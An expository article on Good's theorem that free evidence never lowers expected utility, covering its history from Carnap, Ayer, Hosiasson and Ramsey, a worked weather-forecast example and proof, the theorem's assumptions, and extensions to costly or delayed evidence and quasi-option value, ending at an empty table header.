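# Good's theorem on the value of free evidence, and the rule to use all the evidence one has

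## The rule to use all the evidence, and why it needs a reason

Good's theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967 in a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". The theorem applies to a person who can learn something at no cost before making a choice. If the person chooses by expected utility and revises beliefs by conditionalization (both explained below), the expected value of learning first, judged beforehand, is never lower than that of choosing right away, and is often higher. Philosophers usually cite the theorem to justify the requirement of total evidence, a rule that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap laid down in 1950. Under this rule, a probability that someone applies in a decision must rest on all the evidence available to that person.

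Most people would accept the rule to use all the evidence without asking for a reason. The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked for one in a 1957 paper on the logical conception of probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out his example, in which someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the evidence that the champion jockey will ride, and another relative to that fact plus everything else the bettor knows about the race. Ayer used letters for the two probabilities, but suppose they are 0.6 and 0.3. At even money, the bet is worth taking at 0.6 but not at 0.3. Everybody would use 0.3, and Ayer wanted to know why it would be wrong to use 0.6.

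### Two correct numbers

He was arguing against the logical view of probability, which the economist John Maynard Keynes and later Carnap defended. On this view, a probability is a relation between two statements, a hypothesis and a body of evidence, and its value depends only on what the statements mean, not on anyone's opinion. Carnap's *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955) illustrates this with one die and three observers. The first knows only that the die is a regular cube, and relative to that evidence an ace has probability 1/6. The second also knows that the die is heavily loaded towards one face, but not which. The probability is still 1/6, because the extra evidence doesn't favour any face over another. The third knows that the load favours the ace, and relative to that evidence the probability is above 1/6. All three probabilities are correct, because each is relative to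 different evidence.

The same applies to Eclipse. The horse's probability of winning is 0.6 given the jockey and 0.3 given all the evidence. Both statements are true, and a defender of the logical view seems to have no ground for ranking one above the other.

Carnap did tie these probabilities to betting. For him, saying that a hypothesis has probability 3/5 on some evidence means that a person with that evidence *and no other relevant knowledge* would be unreasonable to bet on it at odds above 3 to 2. So 0.6 is not the reasonable betting rate for someone who knows all about Eclipse. This gets the right answer, but it builds the preference for fuller evidence into the definition, and Ayer could ask why reasonableness should work that way. Carnap treats ordinary talk similarly. When a juror calls the defendant "very probably innocent" without mentioning evidence, he takes the juror to mean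 probable on everything presented at the trial plus the juror's relevant general knowledge. This is a plausible account of what people mean, but it doesn't explain why it is wise to use all the evidence.

### A rule for applying probabilities

The rules of probability do not require a person to use all their evidence. Suppose somebody draws four balls from an urn, each black or white. Carnap assigns a starting probability to each of the sixteen possible sequences and gets every other probability by adding and dividing. On one of his assignments, the probability that the fourth ball is black is 3/5 given that the first three were black, white, black, and 2/3 given only that the first was black. Both results follow from the same sixteen numbers, and they do not conflict. A person who has seen three draws ought to bet at 3/5, but the arithmetic does not imply this.

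According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap placed the requirement to use all the evidence in the methodology of induction, the rules for applying inductive logic, rather than among the laws of that logic. The requirement connects the timeless relation between hypothesis and evidence to a particular person at a particular time by taking the person's fair betting rate to be the probability of the hypothesis given all the relevant evidence they have at that time.

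Without some such rule, true evidence can lead to contradictory probabilities. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, gives the example of a man called Jones. Given that Jones is between fifty and sixty, the probability that he will live at least fifteen more years is *r*. Given that he is between fifty-five and sixty-five, it is *s*, which is lower. Both descriptions are true of him, so anyone who drops the "given that" clauses must conclude that the probability is both *r* and *s*. Carnap's rule blocks both inferences because the two descriptions together put Jones between fifty-five and sixty, and neither *r* nor *s* is the probability given that evidence.

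Deductive logic needs no such rule, because premises that entail a conclusion still entail it when others are added. In probabilistic reasoning, one more fact can reverse a prediction. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, gives the example of a forecaster who lives in a sunny area where it rains on 20% of days. A falling barometer raises the chance of rain to 95%. Schurz grants that the forecaster must fix on some body of evidence to avoid contradiction, and then sharpens Ayer's question by asking why it should be the fullest body, and why the forecaster should not leave out evidence they dislike.

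The puzzle also arises outside the logical view. Someone who takes probabilities to be frequencies in a class of similar cases has to decide whether to class tomorrow with all days in the sunny area or with days that follow a falling barometer. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which one has evidence. Schurz points out that for predictions about a single case, this rule coincides with Carnap's requirement.

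### Does the subjective reading make the rule unnecessary?

The puzzle may seem to vanish on a rival account, the subjective reading, where a probability is a particular person's degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. Suppes held this view and used it to argue that no separate rule about total evidence is needed.

His argument takes one line of algebra. Whatever a person is certain of has probability 1 for that person. For any hypothesis A and any evidence B,

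P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. If P(B) is 1, then P(not-B) is 0, the last term drops out, and P(A) equals P(A | B). So a person with consistent credences who is certain of B already has a credence in A that takes B into account, and the same goes for every other piece of evidence the person is certain of. In Jones's case, *r* and *s* can differ only in the credences of someone who has not yet learned his age. Once it is settled that he is in both age bands, the two figures must agree. Suppes concludes that the apparent paradox comes from mixing the credences a person had before learning something with those the person has after. Carl Hempel had argued along similar lines in 1960.

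Schurz finds this insufficient, for two reasons. First, real people do not have a complete and consistent set of credences. Asked about tomorrow's weather, they recall a few facts that seem relevant and estimate from those, so a rule to recall all the relevant facts, including that a second forecaster disagrees with the first, can change their estimate. The second reason applies even to ideal reasoners. Someone who is certain that the barometer fell cannot consistently keep their credence in rain at 20%, but they can restore consistency by lowering their credence that the barometer fell. A person who wants a sunny day could therefore suppress the unwelcome reading and still have consistent beliefs.

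The second reason seems right. Suppes shows that a person's credences will reflect any evidence they have fully taken in, but consistency at a single moment cannot settle whether to take evidence in, or whether to look at the barometer in the first place. Suppes himself came close to saying so. He ended his paper with what he called another problem of total evidence, that of deciding which part of the incoming information to accept as evidence, and he doubted that anyone had a good theory of it.

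### The vocabulary of the theorem

If the reason for looking at evidence is that it leads to better choices, we need a way to evaluate choices. Good took his from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) became the standard statement of decision theory. A weather example from Schurz can illustrate all the terms.

A state is one way the world might be, outside the chooser's control, such as rain tomorrow or no rain tomorrow. An act is something the chooser can do, with a result that depends on the state. Taking an umbrella keeps a walker dry if it rains, but is just something extra to carry if it doesn't. Utility is a number for how much the chooser values a result. Schurz gives taking the umbrella a utility of 3 if it rains and −1 if it does not, and leaving it at home a utility of 0 either way.

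Credence is degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives the example of Ada, who is 65% sure that it will rain and so has credence 0.65 in rain. Credences must obey the laws of probability. A truth that is certain gets credence 1, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of the credences in each.

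The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, each weighted by the credence in that state. For a walker with credence 0.2 in rain, taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, and leaving it has expected utility 0, so the walker should leave it. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among a rich enough set of acts satisfy a few coherence conditions will choose *as if* maximising expected utility, with one definite set of credences.

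Under conditionalization, the rule for learning, a person who learns E and nothing more sets the new credence in H to the old credence in H given E, which is the old credence in H and E together divided by the old credence in E. Schurz's figures, with a 15% chance of rain when the barometer does not fall, fit a record of 1,600 days on which the barometer fell 100 times and rain followed 95 of those times. When the walker sees it fall, the walker's credence in rain rises from 0.2 to 0.95. Taking the umbrella now has an expected value of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8, so the walker should take it.

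Last, evidence is free when gathering and using it means giving up nothing the person values, such as money, time or other options. Glancing at a barometer in the hall is close enough to free, but putting off the walk for a day to see what the weather does is not. Evidence does not stop being free merely because it is bad news. As Schurz notes, the value of acquiring evidence is separate from the value of the fact it reports, and reading the barometer does not cause the rain.

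### Who saw it before Good

Torsell traces the history of the puzzle before Ayer and of this solution before Good. In a 1914 book, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad spent five pages on the difficulty of saying why a probability based on more evidence is preferable when the person with less evidence has calculated correctly. Keynes returned to the problem in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) and called it "highly perplexing". He thought that two old maxims, Bernoulli's, that one must take into account all the information one has, and Locke's, that one must get all the information one can, did not completely resolve it even together.

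The earliest published solution was "Why do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?", which appeared in *Mind* in January 1931. Its author, Janina Hosiasson, was a Warsaw logician who had spent the academic year 1929/30 in Cambridge. Her opening example is a playing card lying face down. Given only that the card comes from an ordinary pack, the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, so the probability given the mark is 1/5. Hosiasson asks why we prefer the second probability.

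Her answer uses a long series of bets. Before each of *n* trials, the bettor picks one gamble from a fixed menu, and each gamble pays one amount if some event happens and another if it does not. An uninformed bettor knows only a general description of the trials, while an informed bettor also learns, before each trial, which of several more specific kinds it belongs to. Torsell's example is a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins 30%, and the average coin is fair. To add stakes to her example, suppose there are 100 flips, 40 with red coins and 60 with blue, and the bettor bets 1 on heads or tails each time at even odds. The uninformed bettor has credence 0.5 in heads every time, so either bet has an expected value of 0, as does the whole series. The informed bettor bets on heads for red coins, with an expected gain of 0.6 a flip, and on tails for blue coins,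 with an expected gain of 0.4 a flip. The expected gain is 24 from each colour and 48 in total.

In general, the informed bettor can still choose the gamble that the uninformed bettor would pick, and will switch only to one whose expectation, given the colour, is at least as high. The informed bettor's expectation is therefore at least as high for each colour, and so at least as high overall. It is strictly higher if some possible colour makes another gamble better than the uninformed bettor's pick.

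Hosiasson used this reasoning in two arguments. In one, she assumed that the event happens exactly as often as its probability implies, so that red coins land heads in exactly 80% of their flips, and concluded that the informed bettor will *in fact* collect at least as much as the uninformed one. She preferred the other argument because she did not think probabilities had to match frequencies. It compares only the sums of expected gains, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities, so it holds however the coins land. She still assumed that each kind of trial turns up as often as its probability suggests. Torsell finds this puzzling, since the inequality does not need the assumption and the probabilities of the kinds never appear in her equations. One way to read her is that the bettor knows beforehand how many coins of each colour are coming. If so, her result leaves out uncertainty about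 what the evidence will be, which Good's result includes.

She also acknowledged that her answer counts as an answer about knowledge "only from a pragmatistic point of view".

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, died in January 1930 and left a two-page note, "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge", which proves a result much like Good's. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found it in the Ramsey archives in 1986, and it appeared in print in 1990. Hosiasson had read Ramsey's paper on subjective probability in manuscript and acknowledged her debt to it, but there is no sign that she saw the note. Later, David Blackwell (1951) gave economists their standard treatment in a paper on comparing experiments, Savage proved a version in his 1954 book, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) worked out the value of drawing a sample before a business or statistical decision. A footnote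 in the volume that carried Ayer's paper reports that the astronomer Ernst Öpik claimed to have a purely formal argument that more information raises the expected gain from acting on one's probabilities, but Torsell could find no published proof.

Good's contribution was partly a more general proof. Hosiasson had considered one highly structured series of bets, while Good's proof covers any finite list of acts, any finite list of hypotheses and any observation with finitely many possible results, and every probability in it is a credence. But his contribution was mostly to connect Carnap's requirement to the principle of maximising expected utility. Good thought this link might be the main value of his note, and said that "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science" had overlooked it, meaning Ayer and the people who discussed his paper. Savage had proved his theorem three years before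 Ayer's paper appeared, and had not presented it as an answer to Ayer. Good did present his that way. To get from evidence one might gather to evidence one already has, he treated consulting one's own records as one more free observation.

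## Working out what free evidence is worth

A person can calculate what a piece of evidence is worth before seeing it. Suppose a walker has credence 0.3 in rain this afternoon. Going out has utility 10 if the afternoon is dry and −10 if it is wet, and staying in has utility 2 either way. Going out has expected utility 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is more than 2, so a walker who has to choose now goes out, and the value of choosing now is 4.

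Now suppose the walker can first consult a forecaster for free. The forecaster predicts rain before 80% of wet afternoons and dry weather before 80% of dry ones. The walker doesn't yet know what she will predict, so he or she has to work through both possibilities.

She will predict rain if rain is coming and she is right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or if the afternoon will be dry and she is wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The walker's credence that she will predict rain is therefore 0.38. If she does, the walker conditionalizes, and the walker's credence in rain becomes 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Going out then has an expected utility of about −2.63, so the walker stays in and gets 2.

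The probability that she predicts dry weather is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If she does, the walker's credence in rain falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10. Going out then has an expected utility of about 8.06, so the walker goes.

It remains to weight each of these results by the credence that it will come about:

0.38 × 2 + 0.62 × 8.06 = 0.76 + 5.00 = 5.76.

Choosing after the forecast has an expected value of 5.76 and choosing now has an expected value of 4, so the forecast is worth 1.76. The whole gain comes from predictions of rain, because after a prediction of dry weather the walker does what they would have done anyway. A perfect forecast would raise the expected value to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so no evidence about the rain could be worth more than 7.6 − 4 = 3.6 to this walker.

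### The proof

The same steps, written with letters, prove the theorem. Let *a* stand for an act, *s* for a state and *e* for a possible answer, which here is one of the forecaster's two predictions. U(a, s) is the utility of the act in that state. The sign Σ means "add up over all of these", and max means "take the largest". Judged by present credences, the expected utility of an act is

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s),

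and judged by the credences the chooser would have after learning *e*, it is

EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(s | e) × U(a, s).

The present credence in any state is an average of the credences the chooser might come to have, weighted by how likely each answer is: P(s) = Σₑ P(e) × P(s | e). (This is the identity that Suppes used, with any number of answers in place of B and not-B.) Putting it into the formula for EU(a) gives

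EU(a) = Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e).

For going out, this reads 0.38 × (−2.63) + 0.62 × 8.06 = −1 + 5 = 4, as before. A person who chooses now picks the act for which this average is largest, so

value of choosing now = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e).

A person who looks first will pick the best act for whichever answer turns up. Beforehand, that prospect is worth

value of choosing later = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e).

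The value of choosing now is the maximum of an average, and the value of choosing later is the average of the maxima. Let a* be the act that is best now. For each answer *e*, the best act given *e* has an expected utility at least as high as a* has given *e*, because a* is one of the available acts. Multiplying both expected utilities by P(e) preserves this inequality, because P(e) is never negative. Summed over the answers, the first becomes the value of choosing later and the second becomes EU(a*), the value of choosing now. So choosing later is worth at least as much as choosing now, as Good's theorem states.

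A table of the products P(e) × EU(a | e) makes the comparison easy to see.

| | She predicts rain | She predicts dry weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go out | −1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Stay in | 0.76 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

To choose now is to pick one row and take its total, while to choose later is to pick the best entry in each column, here 0.76 and 5.00, and add them. Skyrms observes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two formulas differ only in whether we add over the answers before or after taking the maximum over the acts.

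Filling in the table doesn't require the posterior credences, because P(e) × P(s | e) equals P(s) × P(e | s). Each entry follows from the prior credence in each state, the forecaster's reliability in that state and the utilities. For example, going out when she predicts rain contributes 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = −1. Good's proof, which Torsell reproduces, has this form.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the argument to a government choosing income-tax rates to maximize total after-tax income. It can impose one set of rates on the whole United States or give each state the set that works best there. The tailored rates do at least as well as any uniform set in each state, and everyone lives in exactly one state, so they do at least as well overall. The fifty states stand for the possible answers, and their populations stand for the credences.

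Savage gives an even shorter argument in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972). He treats a person who is about to observe something as choosing a plan that assigns an act to every possible observation. The walker has four such plans. Going out only if the forecast is dry is worth 5.76, going out regardless 4, staying in regardless 2, and going out only if the forecast is for rain 0.24. Because "the person is free to ignore the observation," as Savage puts it, the plans include every choice available without looking. For the walker, those choices are going out regardless and staying in regardless, so looking can only add options.

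His worked example is a shopper deciding whether to buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes that may be poor, fair or excellent. Given the shopper's credences, the best choice is one pound, which has an expected utility of 1. The grocer then offers a taste, which can leave any of five impressions. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans for how much to buy after each impression. The best is to buy nothing after the worst impression, one pound after either of the next two, two pounds after the fourth and three after the best. Its expected utility is 161/128, or about 1.26, so the taste is worth about 0.26. Knowing the quality for certain would be worth 1.

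In Savage's argument, the best plan assigns to each answer the act that is best by the credences conditional on that answer. A person who conditionalizes and then maximizes expected utility will carry out that plan even without having drawn it up, while someone who revises their beliefs in another way may carry out a worse one.

### When looking is worth something

The theorem so far allows the evidence to be worth nothing. According to Pettigrew, it is worth more than nothing exactly when the chooser has positive credence in getting an answer after which the act they would have chosen without looking is no longer among the best. In the weather case, a prediction of rain is such an answer.

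Evidence can change credences without meeting this condition. The walker prefers going out when their credence in rain is below 0.4, since 10 − 20 × 0.4 = 2. Suppose the forecaster is right only 60% of the time. If she predicts rain, the credence in rain rises from 0.3 to 0.18 / 0.46, about 0.39, and the walker still goes out. If she predicts dry weather, it falls to about 0.22, and the walker also goes out. Her forecast is therefore worth nothing to this walker, though it might be worth a good deal to someone who valued staying in more. She would have to be right more than about 61% of the time for her forecast to have any value here.

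Torsell says that looking brings a strict gain unless the same acts are best after every possible answer. This is slightly too generous, because acts can tie. If a prediction of rain brought the credence to exactly 0.4, going out and staying in would be equally good after it, while only going out would be best after a prediction of dry weather. The lists of best acts differ, but the walker can go out either way and so gains nothing by looking.

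Ramsey's note contains a diagram, which Skyrms reproduces, that explains all these cases. For the walker, it has credence in rain along the bottom and the expected utility of the best act up the side. The graph falls in a straight line from 10, at credence 0, to 2, at credence 0.4, and is flat from there on. Without the forecast, the walker has credence 0.3 and expected utility 4. The 80% forecaster will move their credence to 0.10 or 0.63. Weighted by their probabilities, these two credences average 0.3, and the expected utilities at the two points average 5.76. Because the graph bends only upwards, a line joining two of its points never passes below it, so free evidence never lowers expected utility, as the theorem says. The 60% forecaster moves the walker between two points on the same straight stretch, so the average stays at 4.

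In Ramsey's version the chooser can adjust the act continuously, as a walker can by choosing how far to go. Every change in credence then shifts the best act a little, so the graph curves everywhere and any evidence that bears on the question has positive value. With a short list of acts, as in Good's version, the graph has straight stretches on which a small amount of evidence has no value.

The theorem compares looking with not looking, but the same proof also shows that a more informative observation is never worth less than a less informative one. Pettigrew calls one observation at least as informative as another if, in every state, what the person would learn from it includes what they would learn from the other. Suppose the person has already made the less informative observation. Anything the more informative one would add is then free evidence, so the theorem applies again, starting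 from the person's new credences. Not looking is the least informative observation, so the original theorem is a special case. Pettigrew credits the more general result to Hosiasson.

Suppose the walker can also consult a second forecaster, who is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the first's. If the two disagree, their predictions cancel out, the credence in rain returns to 0.3 and the walker goes out. The walker stays in only if both predict rain, which has probability 0.22. The value of choosing after hearing both is 6.08, compared with 5.76 after hearing one. The definition doesn't rank a single 90% forecaster above a single 80% one, since hearing the better forecaster need not reveal what the other would have predicted. Blackwell's more general theory covers such comparisons.

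### The sure-thing principle

The algebra proves the result, but Savage's sure-thing principle gives a better idea of why it should hold. According to this principle, if a person would prefer one option on learning that something is true, and would also prefer that option on learning that it is false, they should prefer it now. Savage's example is a businessman who is considering buying some property and thinks the next presidential election matters to the purchase. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he buys without knowing who will win.

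Pettigrew applies the sure-thing principle to the choice between looking and not looking. If the walker hears a prediction of rain, then by their new credences staying in is worth 2 and the walk they would otherwise have taken is worth −2.63, so they are glad they asked. If they hear a prediction of dry weather, they go out, as they would have done anyway, and have nothing to regret. In general, whatever the answer, the person will pick an act that is best by their new credences, so by those credences it is at least as good as the act they would have picked in ignorance. They will therefore be content to have looked, and by the sure-thing principle they should be content to look now. Savage's full statement adds that an option that is better given one answer and no worse given the other is better overall.

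Expected utility theory satisfies the principle because the expected utility of an act is the average of its expected utilities given each answer, which was the first step of the proof. Savage thought the businessman's principle was too loose to be an axiom, because it refers to what a person would prefer on *knowing* something, and his theory did not define knowledge. He replaced it with a postulate about acts alone. If two acts have the same results in some states, a person's preference between them must depend only on their results in the other states.

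That postulate applies to the forecast. "Ask, then choose" and "go out now" have the same results in every state in which the forecaster predicts dry weather, so only the states in which she predicts rain can matter to the walker's choice, and in those asking is better. Anyone who rejects the postulate, as some theorists of risk do, cannot prove the theorem this way.

### True evidence can leave a person worse off

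The theorem needs a proof because true evidence doesn't always lead to better choices. Pettigrew gives a case in which someone learns a truth and does worse because of it. The weather is sunny, windy or rainy, and the person thinks each equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going outside is worth 14 if it's sunny, 6 if it's windy and 1 if it's rainy, which averages 7, so the person would stay in. In fact it is windy. The person then learns that it is either sunny or windy. Going out now has an expected value of (14 + 6) / 2 = 10, so the person goes out and gets 6, when without the evidence they would have stayed in and got 8.

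The theorem still holds in this case. Suppose that by looking, the person will learn only whether it is rainy. If it is sunny, looking gains them 6, because they go out and get 14 instead of 8. If it is windy, looking leaves them 2 worse off. If it is rainy, they stay in and nothing changes. Each has probability 1/3, so the expected gain from looking is (6 − 2 + 0) / 3, or about 1.33. The person can know all of this in advance, including the one-in-three chance that looking will leave them worse off.

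The walker takes a similar gamble. With probability 0.24 the forecaster correctly predicts rain and spares them a wet walk, a gain of 12. With probability 0.14 she wrongly predicts rain and they miss a dry one, a loss of 8. The average gain is 0.24 × 12 − 0.14 × 8 = 1.76, the same as before. Ahmed and Salow make this point about a racing tip, which might mislead the bettor. Listening is better only in expectation, given the bettor's credences before hearing the tip.

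Those credences may be badly wrong, and the theorem doesn't protect against that. Suppose the walker thinks the forecaster is right 80% of the time when she is right only 40% of the time. The walker will stay in when she predicts rain, go out when she predicts dry weather, and average 2.08, against 4 for someone who ignores her. Asking is still the better choice by the walker's own credences, which are the ones the theorem uses. This is less of a limitation than it may seem for someone deciding whether to look, since people can't decide by credences they don't have. But the theorem doesn't imply that people who look at free evidence will in fact do better.

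### What the proof relies on

Good stated few of his assumptions. Skyrms later made several of the others explicit, as did Pettigrew, Ahmed and Salow, and a post titled *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The walker's case satisfies them all by stipulation, but someone applying the theorem to a real decision has to check that each one holds.

1. **The lists are finite.** There are finitely many acts, states and answers, so that there is always a best act and every sum is an ordinary one. Skyrms notes that the argument extends to infinite lists under suitable mathematical conditions.
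2. **Credences in the states do not depend on the act.** The proof weights the results of every act by the same P(s), as Savage's theory does. In Richard Jeffrey's rival theory the weights are the probabilities of the states *given* the act, and Skyrms shows that the theorem fails there.
3. **Credences are precise.** The chooser has one definite credence in each state and each answer, and these obey the laws of probability. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, argue that the theorem does not carry over to people whose beliefs are imprecise.
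4. **The chooser maximises expected utility**, now and after the evidence comes in, and is certain beforehand of doing so later. The formula for choosing later puts the best act after each answer, so it overstates the value of looking for someone who might then choose badly.
5. **The chooser conditionalizes on the answer**, and is certain of this beforehand too. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxes the requirement to cover evidence that makes an answer more probable without making it certain.
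6. **The possible answers form a partition, and the chooser learns the true one.** In every state exactly one answer is true, and the chooser learns that answer and nothing else. Without this, the present credence in a state need not be the average of the later ones, and a person's choices after looking need not add up to the best plan.
7. **Looking does not change the state.** The walker's question to the forecaster has no effect on the rain, or on anything else that the results depend on.
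8. **Looking does not change the acts.** Every act open to the chooser now is still open afterwards, and it has the same utility in each state as before. Reading a plot summary before choosing a crime novel breaks this condition, because the summary spoils the novel.
9. **Looking is free.** The formula for choosing later takes nothing off for what the evidence costs.

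## Charging for the cost of evidence and of delay

Evidence usually costs something, so the person works out its gross value as before and then subtracts the price. The 80% forecaster's prediction is worth 1.76 to the walker, so buying it brings a net gain of 0.76 at a price of 1 and a net loss of 0.24 at a price of 2. Net value can therefore be negative, although gross value never is. No forecast can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth 3.6 here, so the walker can turn down a forecaster who charges 4 without asking how reliable she is.

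Subtracting the price of evidence from its expected value works only if paying lowers utility by the same amount in every outcome. Paying may lower utility more in some outcomes, for instance if the walker will need the money for a taxi when it rains. The walker then has to include the price in the utility of each outcome and recalculate the expected utilities.

The cost also includes the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time or money. If calling the forecaster takes ten minutes that the walker would otherwise spend on something worth 2, the call costs 2, even though no money changes hands. Pettigrew applies this to inquiry in general, arguing that a person should stop inquiring once some other available act has a higher expected utility, whether that act is a different inquiry or making a sandwich.

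### When to stop

A second, independent forecaster with 80% accuracy adds only 0.32 to the value of choosing, so if each forecast costs 0.5, the walker shouldn't order both at the start.

But the walker can hear the first forecast before deciding about the second. If the first is for dry weather, the second is useless, because the walker will go out either way. If the first is for rain, there is a 0.42 chance that the second will contradict it, and the walker would then go out, which is worth 4, instead of staying in for 2. The second forecast is then worth 0.42 × 2 = 0.84, more than its price.

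The general rule for stopping looks ahead in the same way. Let V(p) be the value of having credence *p* in rain when more forecasts are for sale at a price *c* each, and let *pₑ* be the credence after hearing answer *e*. Then

V(p) = the larger of (i) the expected utility of the best act at *p*, and (ii) Σₑ P(e) × V(pₑ) − c.

The walker stops when (i) is at least as large as (ii). Because V appears on both sides, (ii) includes the value of being able to buy more forecasts later.

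Suppose there are plenty of independent forecasters, each 80% accurate and charging 0.5. The solution to the equation is to keep buying forecasts until dry predictions lead by one or rain predictions lead by two. After costs, this plan is worth about 5.65, compared with 5.26 for buying one forecast and 4 for buying none.

Pettigrew notes that someone who cares only about the decision in hand has no reason to keep inquiring once no evidence they have the resources to gather could change their choice, even if more evidence would make their credences more accurate. It can also be right to change plans partway through an inquiry. In his example, a detective who is working through a day of security-camera footage because DNA testing seemed too expensive should switch on learning that the testing is cheap. It can be reasonable to try a locked door twice, even though the second tug will almost certainly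 give the same result and can hardly change one's credence, because it takes almost no effort and a burglary could be costly.

### When a little evidence is worth nothing

Stopping as soon as the next observation is not worth its cost can be a mistake, because several observations together may be worth more than they cost. Suppose two forecasters have both predicted rain, so the walker's credence in rain is about 0.87. A third forecast is worth nothing by itself, because even a prediction of dry weather would only lower the credence to 0.63, and the walker would still stay in. But if the third and fourth forecasters both predict dry weather, the credence falls to 0.3 and the walker goes out. The chance of that is about 0.12, so the two forecasts together are worth about 0.23. If they cost 0.1 each, the pair is worth buying.

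Pettigrew compares such a series to a course of dental treatment in which some visits leave the patient worse off. Starting makes sense if the patient is confident enough of finishing, the whole course brings a large enough improvement, and an interruption would not do too much harm.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Unless the information is useless in any amount, its marginal value must therefore rise over some range. For example, the walker's forecast is worthless until the forecaster's reliability passes about 61%. Its value then rises by 0.092 for each extra percentage point, up to 3.6 at 100%.

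Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and signals. In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001) point out that most analyses of how much information to buy don't fit those assumptions, and they give conditions under which the Radner-Stiglitz result still holds in a more general setting.

The value of a small amount of information also depends on what "a small amount" means. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move a person's credences, using for example the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For each amount, he then picks the evidence that is most useful for the decision. On this measure, returns never increase, and the first small amount has positive value, because a small amount of information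 can be a small chance of a strong signal as well as a weak signal. A one-in-ten chance of hearing the 80% forecaster contains a tenth as much information as hearing her for certain, and it is worth a tenth as much, 0.176. If Whitmeyer instead picks the least useful evidence of each amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

So whether small amounts of evidence are worth having depends on which kinds are available. A person who can only get weak signals may do best to buy many or none. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell study someone with a fixed budget for testing several options before choosing one. When there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some and test the rest thoroughly than to test them all a little. According to *Free Information Acquisition* (2023), people who expect free information later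 can have reason to buy more now. For the walker with credence 0.87, for example, the third forecast becomes worth something if a fourth will arrive for free.

### When waiting is the price

Often the evidence is free but comes late. Suppose the forecaster charges nothing but doesn't speak until noon, and a walk that starts at noon is worth 1 less than one that starts now, whatever the weather. The walker loses this 1 only after a prediction of dry weather, which has probability 0.62, so waiting is worth 5.76 − 0.62 = 5.14. That is still more than the 4 from going now. If the late start lowers the walk's value by 3, waiting is worth 3.90, and the walker should go now. The break-even loss is about 2.84.

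Delay can also remove an act. If the last bus to the hills leaves before noon and the walker waits until noon, the walker can only stay in, which is worth 2. Even a perfect forecast at noon would be useless, and waiting for it would leave the walker 2 worse off.

The general formula has to allow for both effects. Let A be the set of acts open now and B the set open after waiting, and let EU′ be the expected utility of an act done later, with all the losses from lateness counted. Then

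value of choosing now = max over A of EU(a),

value of waiting = Σₑ P(e) × (max over B of EU′(a | e)).

Any fee for the evidence is subtracted from the second line. If a*, the act that is best now, is missing from B or has lost value, Good's inequality no longer follows.

Part of it survives, though. Subtracting the first line from the second and rearranging gives

gain from waiting = [Σₑ P(e) × (max over B of EU′(a | e)) − max over B of EU′(a)] − [max over A of EU(a) − max over B of EU′(a)].

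The first bracket is the value of the evidence to someone who has already decided to wait. By Good's theorem it is never negative, because it compares choosing from the same set B with and without the evidence. The second bracket is the loss from delay, which the theorem does not cover. It can be large or small, or even negative if time brings new acts or makes the old ones cheaper. Anyone who cites the theorem in favour of waiting still has to show that the first bracket is larger than the second.

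### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists arrived at the first bracket by studying developments that cannot be undone, such as building on wild land (Arrow and Fisher, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974; Claude Henry, 1974). A planner who waits can use what is learned in the meantime to decide whether to build. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present.

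Traeger (2013) gives a numerical example in *What's the Option?*. A project costs 1 and will bring benefits of either 4 or 0, each with probability 1/2. Doing it now is worth −1 + 2 = 1, and not doing it is worth 0. Before the next period, the planner will learn which benefit the project would bring. The value of a project started in the next period is multiplied by a discount factor β, which is below 1. A planner who waits but ignores the news will go ahead anyway, which is worth β. A planner who waits and uses the news will go ahead only if the benefit is 4, which is worth β × 1/2 × (4 − 1) = 1.5β. The quasi-option value is the difference, 0.5β.

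| Discount factor β | Go ahead now | Wait, ignore the news | Wait, use the news | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
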